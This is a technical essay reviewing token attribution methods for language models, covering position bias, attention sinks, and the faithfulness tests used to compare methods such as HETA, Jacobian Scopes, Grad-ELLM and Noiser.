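Pramanik and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 texts, each consisting of a passage from a story, a passage from a science dataset, and a question about the science passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer, and the labels include only words that both chose. The benchmark score is the share of attribution on those words minus the share on the story. Because the shares add up to 1, the benchmark score must lie between −1 and 1 when attributions are nonnegative. The paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and 3.35 to 3.78 for ReAGent, which the stated definition can't produce. The science passage always comes second, so a method that merely favoured recent words would score well.

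HETA has a very large lead on the soft perturbation test, which weakens tokens in proportion to their scores. For GPT-J on word pairs separated by a distracting sentence, it scored 10.3, and the next best method scored 2.05. With ordinary deletion on the same model and task, HETA scored 0.60, ReAGent 0.57 and integrated gradients 0.52. The results for the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, look unreliable because four of the older methods each have exactly the same soft perturbation score on all three datasets.

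The ablations removed parts of the method on GPT-J. The first column is the soft perturbation score, and the second is the benchmark score.

| Version | Soft perturbation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 9.78 | 4.70 |
| Attention flow only | 3.12 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 2.97 |
| Masking only | 2.23 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and masking, no gate | 4.31 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and masking, equal gate | 3.89 | 1.54 |

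The combination did much better than any of its parts. However, the last two rows should be identical after normalization, because an equal gate multiplies every token's score by the same number. The 9.78 is also supposed to be an average over three datasets, but the main results for those datasets average 7.8. The ablations used samples of 1,000 texts per dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

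Another test compares active sentences with their passive versions, such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers were visited by the doctors". It matches the words across the two versions and correlates their rankings. HETA's correlation was 0.91. This is a reasonable way to check whether scores follow meaning instead of phrasing, but scores that stay the same when words move do better on it, so a method that ignored order completely could get a perfect result.

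### Jacobian Scopes: one backward pass, three questions

*Jacobian Scopes* relies on first derivatives and takes far less computation. Let $y$ be the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes all its logits, and let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ describes how small changes to the embedding change $y$. The method picks a direction $v$ and scores the token by

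$$\text{Influence}_t = \bigl\|v^{\mathsf T} J_t\bigr\|_2,$$

which is the largest change in $y$ along $v$ that a small change to the token could cause, relative to the size of the change. One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens. There are three choices of $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the vector that turns $y$ into the logit of a chosen token, so it explains that logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole next-token distribution most.
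- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, so it explains the length of $y$, which controls the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope finds its direction from the matrix

$$F = W^{\mathsf T}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\mathsf T}\bigr) W,$$

where $W$ turns $y$ into logits and $p$ contains the next-token probabilities. The direction is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. This detour is necessary because the divergence between the original and altered predictions is smallest, at zero, when nothing has changed. Its gradient there is zero for every token, so only second-order changes can tell tokens apart. The main direction accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but including up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

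Temperature Scope is based on the fact that lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor. If two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Doubling the length of $y$ changes the logits to 4 and 0, which raises that probability to 98%.

The paper tested the method on LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word depends on distant context, and on German-English translations from IWSLT2017. It blanked out the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in 1,000 passages from each and averaged the resulting change in the correct word's log-probability. More negative numbers are better. "Older method" is the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input, and "Scope" is the best of the three variants.

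| Model | LAMBADA: older method | LAMBADA: Scope | Translation: older method | Translation: Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 | −1.86 | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.56 | −1.67 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.55 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.20 |

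A Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The difference was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation, and integrated gradients did better for Gemma-3 4B. Most of the gains are small compared with the gap between any of these methods and random scores, which ranged from −0.18 to −0.42. Picking the best of three variants on the same passages also gives the Scopes a slight advantage.

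The best variant was always Fisher or Temperature Scope, even though the test measures the probability of the correct word and neither variant is given that word. The paper's explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are usually the ones the likely predictions depend on. Working without the correct word is useful for open-ended text, where there may be no single correct next word.

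None of the variants gives word order its own score. The derivatives pass through the causal mask and the position encoding, so they reflect order wherever the model uses it. At the real text, the absolute values of the derivatives for "not good" are 4 for "not" and 1 for "good", and for "good not" they are 1 and 2. These equal the absolute values of the occlusion scores.

The paper's experiments with number sequences have the same limit. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a random walk, Temperature Scope assigned more influence to later numbers than to earlier ones. The paper suggests that the earlier values were less relevant because the walk had drifted away from them. A general preference for recent positions could produce a similar pattern, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

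Extending the method to position would be difficult. GPT-2 adds the token embedding and the position vector together, so the derivatives with respect to the two are always equal, and both would get the same score. LRP avoids this by also accounting for the size of each vector. With rotary encoding, one could differentiate with respect to a token's position number, since the angle changes smoothly with it. But in the standard version, the fastest pairs of coordinates turn by 57 degrees per position, so the effect of a tiny shift poorly predicts the effect of moving the token a whole position.

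## Do attribution methods favour certain positions regardless of content?

The random-walk experiment didn't show whether the model relied more on recent numbers or the method favoured recent positions. The same doubt arises whenever the first or last sentence of a prompt gets the top score. One way to test for this bias is to train a model on data in which no position matters.

### Random text with random labels

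Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, built three datasets of random 20-token sequences with random labels. One used "table", "the" and periods, another used periods and commas, and the third shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer masked model with rotary encoding, ten times each with different random seeds. The classifiers did no better than chance. If neither the classifier nor the attribution method is biased toward a position, each of the 20 positions should get the highest attribution score in about 5% of texts.

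Kamp and colleagues recorded where the top scores fell and compared the distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They defined three measures:

- Bias-cons is the average distance between runs with different seeds, so a low value means that the runs agree.
- Bias-agg is the distance between the distribution for all ten runs together and an even spread.
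- Bias-attr is a method's average distance from the other methods on the same model.

The table gives Bias-agg for positions. For scale, if one position got 60% of the top scores and the other 19 shared the rest equally, Bias-agg would be 0.53.

| Method | Words and periods: BERT | Words and periods: ModernBERT | Periods and commas: BERT | Periods and commas: ModernBERT | Punctuation: BERT | Punctuation: ModernBERT |
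|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

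Partition SHAP approximates Shapley values by grouping tokens, and LIME fits a linear model to versions of the text with random tokens removed. The usual formula for integrated gradients already multiplies by the input, so it corresponds to the last row. The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns, and it strongly favoured the first position with ModernBERT on periods and commas. In BERT, position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the text.

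We should expect attributions to be spread evenly across positions only if the classifier itself treats all positions alike, and chance accuracy doesn't guarantee that. A classifier trained on random labels still outputs a probability for each text, and that probability may depend mostly on the first token because of pretraining or random starting weights. Kamp and colleagues accept that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the method's, but they argue that part of it comes from the methods because different methods give different results for the same classifiers. On BERT with periods and commas, for example, Bias-agg was 0.53 for the gradient and 0.11 for integrated gradients. This difference is good evidence that the choice of method matters, but the two methods also measure different things. A classifier could be most sensitive to a small change in one position, which the gradient measures,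 while another position contributed more to the change from the baseline, which integrated gradients measures.

In all six columns, the method that differed most from the others also had the highest Bias-agg. Kamp and colleagues tentatively conclude that an outlying explanation is more likely to be wrong. However, if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it must also be far from the others.

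### Positions against words

The same experiment also measured lexical bias, which is bias towards particular words or punctuation marks. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, while BERT had less lexical bias in 15 of 18. On the punctuation dataset, the average position bias was 0.30 for BERT and 0.06 for ModernBERT, and the average lexical bias was 0.19 for BERT and 0.29 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two biases.

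Part of the trade-off probably comes from counting only the top token in each text. Because the tokens are in random order, a method that always picked the first token would pick every type of token equally often, and one that always picked the question mark would pick every position equally often. A strong position bias therefore limits how strong the lexical bias can be, and vice versa. The plain gradient on ModernBERT comes close to both extremes. Its position bias is 0.66 and its lexical bias is 0.01 on periods and commas, compared with 0.05 and 0.56 on the punctuation dataset. Results from two models that also differ in size and training data can't establish a more general rule.

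The follow-up used real sentences and a task the models could learn, detecting causal statements. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders. If the top score always goes to the sentence with the strongest signal, it falls on each of the three positions equally often across the six orders. Both models classified the texts almost perfectly. BERT's scores leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, Bias-agg was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and only 0.01 with LIME.

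Moving sentences is a better test than using random text because the words stay the same. But each causal text contains three sentences that would justify the answer, so a classifier could legitimately rely on whichever comes last.

### Position profiles of autoregressive models

Kamp and colleagues tested only classifiers built on masked models. For autoregressive models, the closest evidence comes from the sliding-window study by Rahimi and colleagues. Their variant of integrated gradients is layer conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?* to measure how much attribution flows through a hidden unit. For position $s$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

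$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\, \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

where $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is coordinate $d$ of the representation at that position and $f$ is the logit of the next token. As in integrated gradients, $\alpha$ fades in the input, here from zero vectors. The first factor is the logit's sensitivity to the representation, and the second is how fast the representation is changing. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is the same as integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path that the representations actually take. Conductance therefore also depends on the choice of baseline.

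Rahimi and colleagues rescaled the scores to add up to 1 and averaged them over all windows. With ten-word windows, an even spread would give any two positions 20% of the credit. The last two positions got 30 to 40% in the early layers of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, and their share rose steadily with depth. The first two positions got over 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but much less in Phi-2, and their share generally shrank in later layers. Windows of 50 words gave similar profiles with a deeper dip in the middle.

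The rise with depth is partly built into the measure. Conductance scores a position's representation in a given layer, not the word that entered the model there. The model predicts the next token from the last position alone, so in the final layer that position must get all the credit. In "The capital of France is", the final-layer score of "is" would be 100% even if the answer depended entirely on "France". The rising share shows information moving to the last position, as it must in any autoregressive transformer, and only scores at the input measure reliance on the words themselves.

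Rahimi and colleagues take the correlation of over 0.99 between profiles for normal and scrambled text as evidence that the profiles reflect the model's internal structure. Scrambling rules out grammar and meaning as the cause, but a method that favoured recent positions would give equally stable results. The correlation can also be high when one position dominates, even if the profiles differ elsewhere. For example, two profiles might both give 55% to the last position and 5% to the ninth. If the first eight positions alternate between 6% and 4% in one profile and between 4% and 6% in the other, the correlation is still 0.993.

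The profiles weren't completely independent of content. Function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their importance in recent positions than nouns and verbs did. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that conductance is an approximation and that other methods might give different results.

### Comparing methods and untrained models

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compares a gradient-based method with occlusion using zeroed embeddings on ten autoregressive models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Averaged over many texts, both methods' profiles were typically U-shaped, with more influence at the two ends than in the middle. Turning one profile into the other would require moving the credit by an average of 6% of the text's length, or about 15 tokens in a 256-token text. Because the two methods work differently,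 this agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of either produced the overall shape.

The same study includes a clear case of a method causing bias. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last position. Its simplest form ignores residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so let part of a representation pass through unchanged. The table shows the result for three tokens when every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens.

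| Layers | Attention only (tokens 1, 2, 3) | Half attention, half residual (tokens 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

Under a causal mask, credit can only move backwards and can't leave the first token, so with enough layers the attention-only version assigns it all to that token. In Herasimchyk and colleagues' experiments, the attention-only profile was on average 62% of the text's length away from the gradient profile. Using the measured strength of the residual connection in each layer reduced the gap to 9%, while assuming an equal split between attention and the residual connection in every layer hardly helped. The attention-flow term in HETA also multiplies attention weights along paths, so it may favour early tokens for the same reason.

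The right-hand column of the table has a U shape in the second and third rows, although the example involves no training and no position encoding. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same shape in the gradient profiles of two real architectures, Qwen2-0.5B and GPT-2, with random weights. Removing rotary encoding from Qwen2 made almost no difference. After training, Qwen2's profile was still U-shaped, with a deeper dip in the middle and new spikes at document boundaries.

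A U-shaped attribution profile can come from the model's architecture, as well as from its training or the attribution method. Small changes at the ends of a text affect an untrained network's output more than changes in the middle, so the gradients are correct even though the network hasn't learned to rely on anything. A U-shaped profile in a trained model is therefore evidence of learned reliance only where it differs from the untrained model's profile. Rahimi and colleagues didn't report profiles for untrained models, so their results can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

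### The first token as an attention sink

Trained models often use the first token as an attention sink, a term that *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start-of-text token in a typical prompt. This token received an average weight of at least 0.8 from 46% of attention heads in the 8B model and 78% in the 405B model.

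Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies, describe a common explanation for attention to the first token. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere. The first token can receive it because every later token can attend to the first, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the other tokens' representations. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, which leaves the representation almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues argue that attending to the first token keeps deep models from mixing the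 tokens' representations too much.

Methods that use attention weights as attribution scores will overrate such a token, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that averaged attention weights are unreliable for attribution. Other methods can give it high scores too. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input with a form of relevance propagation. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start token. They suspected that the attention sink was the cause and excluded the token. The start token also received much of the template credit in Nguyen's experiment.

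A high score for the start token can be correct. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with this token always in first position, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The models needed the token even though it contained no information about the text, since the causal mask makes its representation the same for every prompt. Attention sinks at other positions can carry content, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in models for images and text encode global information.

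In models trained without a fixed start token, the first token usually becomes an attention sink, so an ordinary word at the start of a prompt may get a high score for a reason unrelated to its meaning. When there is a start token, a user can keep it in place throughout the calculation and give it no score, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does with Llama's structural tokens. Calculating its score and then hiding it is less satisfactory, because the remaining scores no longer add up to the total.

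### Controls for position bias

The most informative control is to move one sentence through the prompt and, at each position, compare its attribution score with the effect of removing it. Suppose a prompt has three unrelated sentences, one of which gives a refund deadline. The table shows invented results for a question about the deadline, with two possible outcomes of the removal test.

| Place of the sentence | Share of attribution | Drop in log-probability, outcome A | Drop in log-probability, outcome B |
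|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 30% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Last | 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In outcome A, the model relies on the sentence equally in every position, so the method causes the differences in attribution. In outcome B, the model relies on the sentence less when it is in the middle, and the scores correctly reflect this. The test works only if no other sentence gives the deadline, because removing a sentence doesn't show how much the model relies on information that is repeated elsewhere.

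Shuffling the words is simpler but less informative. If the first position still scores high when it holds a random word, the original word's meaning didn't cause the high score, but either the model or the method could have. Running the same test on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the architecture.

Another control is to put a few neutral sentences before the prompt. If the high score stays at the first position instead of moving with the word that was originally there, that word was probably acting as a sink. The added text should be varied, because *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a repeated token, such as a string of "the", draws about as much attention in the intermediate layers as the first token does. In models with learned position vectors, the extra text also changes the vector each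 later token receives, which can itself affect the output.

A position-only baseline, the average score at each position across the other prompts, is useful when there are many prompts of similar length and layout. If the first sentence gets 30% of the credit and first sentences average 28%, we learn little about this particular sentence from its score. A middle sentence with 12%, where the average is 5%, stands out more. But subtracting the average would also hide any real tendency of the model to rely on first sentences, so it's better to report the original score alongside the difference.

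## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

A method can pass every control for position bias and still be useless, since even random scores favour no position. Checking faithfulness directly is hard because nobody has a separate record of what a language model relied on. Most studies therefore remove tokens that the method scores as important and check whether the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

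Deletion and insertion tests remove or add tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and record the model's output at each step. Two common measures summarize the resulting curves. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write them as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{l=0}^{n} \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\bigr], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{l=0}^{n} \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\bigr],$$

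where $f$ is the probability of the original output, $x_{-l}$ is the text without its $l$ highest-scoring tokens, and $x_{+l}$ is the text with only those tokens. Good attributions have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Many studies use only a few points on the curve. Hase and colleagues, for instance, average sufficiency over versions that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

For the invented review "not good", the model gives an unfavourable sentence a probability of 88%. The probability drops to 12% without "not", 73% without "good", and 50% without either. A method that ranks "not" first gets a comprehensiveness of (0 + 0.76 + 0.38) / 3 = 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0.18. A method that ranks "good" first gets 0.18 and 0.38, which is worse on both measures because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

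These figures, like Shapley values, would be the same for a model that ignores word order, so the tests can't show whether an attribution handles order correctly.

### Tests that favour their own kind

Deletion tests also favour attribution methods that work by deleting tokens. Zhou and Shah prove this for two simple tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked token changes the predicted class, and the other correlates the scores with the effects of removing each token separately. Occlusion is optimal on both because it scores each token by the effect of removing it.

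Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to game because they remove several tokens at once, but Zhou and Shah show that one can search for the ranking that scores best on them. Their search adds one token to the ranking at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. On film reviews classified by a RoBERTa model, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.74. The next best methods were LIME (0.68) and Shapley values (0.61), which, like the two metrics, remove several words at once. Occlusion scored 0.51 and random rankings 0.22.

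Zhou and Shah recommend using the search as an attribution method. They argue that anyone who accepts the test as a measure of quality has no reason to prefer a ranking that does worse on it. This is a fair challenge, but if the test also defines importance, it gives no independent evidence that the definition is a good one.

Tests that move tokens are circular in the same way as tests that delete them. Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap's position scores by moving tokens to the ends of the sequence, which favours OrdShap because it also computes those scores by moving tokens.

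Someone who controls the model can also manipulate the results. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how to raise both measures without changing the model's predictions or explanations, by changing its confidence on the shortened texts, which are used only in the test.

### Soft tests

Removing whole tokens produces out-of-distribution inputs and ignores the size of the scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore proposed deleting parts of every token's embedding at random. For soft sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps each coordinate with a probability of 80%. For soft comprehensiveness, it loses each coordinate with that probability.

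One study counted how often each test rated a real attribution above random scores, using five attribution methods and four datasets with BERT-type classifiers. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 53% of cases and soft sufficiency in 46%, compared with 39% and 35% for the ordinary versions. Ties counted against a test, which may explain some of the low figures, but a test that rates the real attribution higher only about half the time is weak evidence for any single text.

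Zhao and Shan adapted the soft tests to generated text by comparing the whole next-token distribution before and after the input is changed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version has a serious fault because it favors methods whose scores are higher on average, even if their rankings are poor. Such a method keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, so the output stays closer to the original, and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, so the output changes more.

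In their check on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than six of the seven real methods (higher is better in this version).

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

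Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. The table shows this for "not good" with three invented attributions. Soft sufficiency is 1 if the prediction doesn't change and 0 if it changes at least as much as it does when both words are missing.

| Attribution | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Average | Soft sufficiency | Corrected to an average of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
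| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

C comes first in the uncorrected test because it usually leaves the whole review in place, even though it doesn't distinguish the words. The correction puts C last and makes A and B identical, because B's scores are the squares of A's. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

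### Eight methods under the corrected test

Huang and Chan also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. Its score for token $i$ in one layer is

$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Bigr),$$

where $v_{ic}$ is coordinate $c$ of the token's value vector and $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that coordinate of the attention output. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Softmax weights would concentrate the credit on a few tokens, and this rescaling spreads it out. The final score combines several layers.

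The comparison used three classification datasets and two open-ended text datasets. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Higher is better throughout. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline, and value zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero.

| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
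|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
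| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

No method is clearly best on sufficiency, though all eight beat random scores. Grad-ELLM ranks first on comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where the values are far larger than on the other four datasets (2.40 for Grad-ELLM and 1.89 for random scores). Without BoolQ, value zeroing averages 0.568, attention 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003 and random scores by only 0.021.

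The set-up also helped Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan tried it with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept the best setting for each model and dataset, judged by the same test. They gave integrated gradients 16 points per path, although similar models seem to need hundreds, and limited ReAGent to 32 steps, although it took more than 100 on average in Zhao and Shan's runs. These limits are understandable given the computation involved, but they make ReAGent's low rank hard to interpret.

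### Should attention adjust to the missing words?

When a test blanks out a word, the model normally recomputes its attention, so the change in output reflects both the missing word and the shift in attention. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version of the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text, so that blanking a word removes only its content.

The choice can change which method ranks first. With frozen attention, value zeroing had the best comprehensiveness on Llama (0.532), and Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh of eight methods (0.500). Grad-ELLM stayed first on Mistral.

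Recomputing attention better shows how the model would respond to a different text, while freezing it better shows which words supplied content to the original. But a word-order test that froze the attention weights would miss the effect of rotary encoding even if it moved the words, because rotary encoding affects the model only through those weights.

### Noiser and the other rankings

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ranked Noiser first of ten methods on six autoregressive models, using the uncorrected soft tests. For each token, Noiser finds the most noise the model can take without changing its prediction. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to every token in turn and scores each token by the resulting drop in the output's probability. Some of Noiser's lead could come from higher average scores, which the tests didn't control for.

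A second test in the same study had a different winner. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was given only the top-ranked half of the words in a prompt and had to predict the missing word. It succeeded 51% of the time with occlusion's words and 45% with Noiser's, and occlusion did better for five of the six models. This test has a weakness too, because Llama can answer "basketball" from its own knowledge when given "LeBron James" and "sport", whatever the original model relied on.

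The Noiser study and Huang and Chan's study both used WikiBio, a set of biographies for the model to continue, and both included a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares the four methods they share. The Noiser column uses a logarithmic scale on which random scores get 0. Huang and Chan's column is the sum of corrected sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and random scores get 1.015.

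| Method | Noiser study | Huang and Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.37 | 1.215 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.27 | 1.219 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.238 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.55 | 1.243 |

The two studies rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. The versions of Llama and the details of the tests differ, and the gaps in the right-hand column are small, so this may be partly chance. But a reader choosing a method for this task would make opposite choices depending on which study they followed.

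Huang and Chan, like the Noiser study and *Jacobian Scopes*, found that integrated gradients is little or no better than gradient times input.

### When masking changes the tokens

In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) measured a further problem with comparing deletion curves between models. They studied models that predict whether a certain protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Researchers test attributions for these models by replacing important letters of the sequence with "N", for unknown.

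HyenaDNA reads one letter per token, so a stretch of 512 letters always takes 513 tokens. DNABERT-2 groups common combinations of letters into one token, and an "N" breaks up these groups. Replacing 50 letters with "N" raised DNABERT-2's average token count from 112 to 186, and replacing 300 raised it to 446. The areas under the two models' curves are therefore not comparable, because HyenaDNA's curve measures the loss of evidence, while DNABERT-2's also includes the effect of the change in tokenization.

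Language models have the same problem if a program replaces words with a written placeholder and tokenizes the text again. Replacing the embeddings instead avoids it. But two models may still split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so deleting the top 10% of tokens may remove different words for each model.

Han and Kim also found a curve that could not be read as a measure of lost evidence. For the protein CTCF, the predicted probability of binding started at 0.68, fell to 0.56 after 32 letters were replaced, then rose to 0.77 after 128. With every letter replaced it was still 0.60, so the model predicted binding from a sequence that contained no information. They recommend reporting the prediction for a fully masked input, which takes one run of the model, before showing any curve.

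### Planting the answer

A more convincing test uses a model trained to follow a planted rule, so the basis for its predictions is known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* added special tokens to film reviews and online comments and trained classifiers on the mixture. Under one of the planted rules, a text belongs to class 0 if token #0 comes before token #1, and to class 1 if the order is reversed. Neither token alone predicts the class. The trained models classified nearly 100% of such texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the planted tokens must have determined the predictions.

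The table shows the share of the two planted tokens that each method ranked in its top two, averaged over three datasets.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.87 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a method that does well on one architecture may do badly on another. Neither model is autoregressive in the sense of generating text, so the plain gradient may not do as well on a current language model.

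A method also gets a perfect score on this test for finding the two tokens, even if it attributes nothing to their order. The same study planted another rule in which two tokens determine the class only if both are present, in any order. The gradient found those tokens in BERT almost as reliably. The highlighted words would therefore look similar for both rules, and a reader couldn't tell from them which rule the model had learned.

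Lu and Datta's symbol tasks come closer, because they include networks that agree on a sequence but differ in their use of order. These networks are trained, however, so some doubt remains about how they solve their tasks. *Tracr* (2023) removes that doubt by compiling a human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that the known program can serve as the correct answer when checking other explanations. But Tracr's models can't produce probabilities for the next token, and they are much simpler than trained models, so a method that works on them may fail on trained language models.

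### A test for word order

An order-specific test for an autoregressive model could start with two fine-tuned copies of the same model and prompts that can contain two made-up words, "zol" and "mip". When both words occur, the first copy, the order model, continues with "red" if "zol" comes first and "blue" if "mip" comes first. The second copy, the presence model, continues with "red" in either order. When only one of the words occurs, both models assign equal probability to "red" and "blue".

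Suppose the log-odds of "red" are +3 in both models when "zol" comes before "mip" in the prompt. In the order model, swapping the two words changes the log-odds to −3.

| Method and model | zol | mip | Place of "zol" | Place of "mip" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, either model | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Ordinary Shapley values, either model | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Order-sensitive Shapley (absolute), order model | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
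| Order-sensitive Shapley (absolute), presence model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A method passes if its scores for this one prompt differ between the models in the right way. Occlusion and ordinary Shapley values fail. Their scores would differ if one also scored the swapped prompt, where occlusion gives each word −3 in the order model and +3 in the presence model. But running each model on both prompts reveals the difference without any attribution.

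The test should also include natural text, since made-up words may be unusually easy to find. A suitable prompt is "Yesterday the doctors visited the lawyers. The people who received the visit were the". Swapping "doctors" and "lawyers" keeps the same tokens, the same length and the same ending, and both versions are ordinary English. With $F$ for the log-odds of "lawyers" against "doctors", the effect of order is

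$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F(\text{original}) - F(\text{swapped})\bigr].$$

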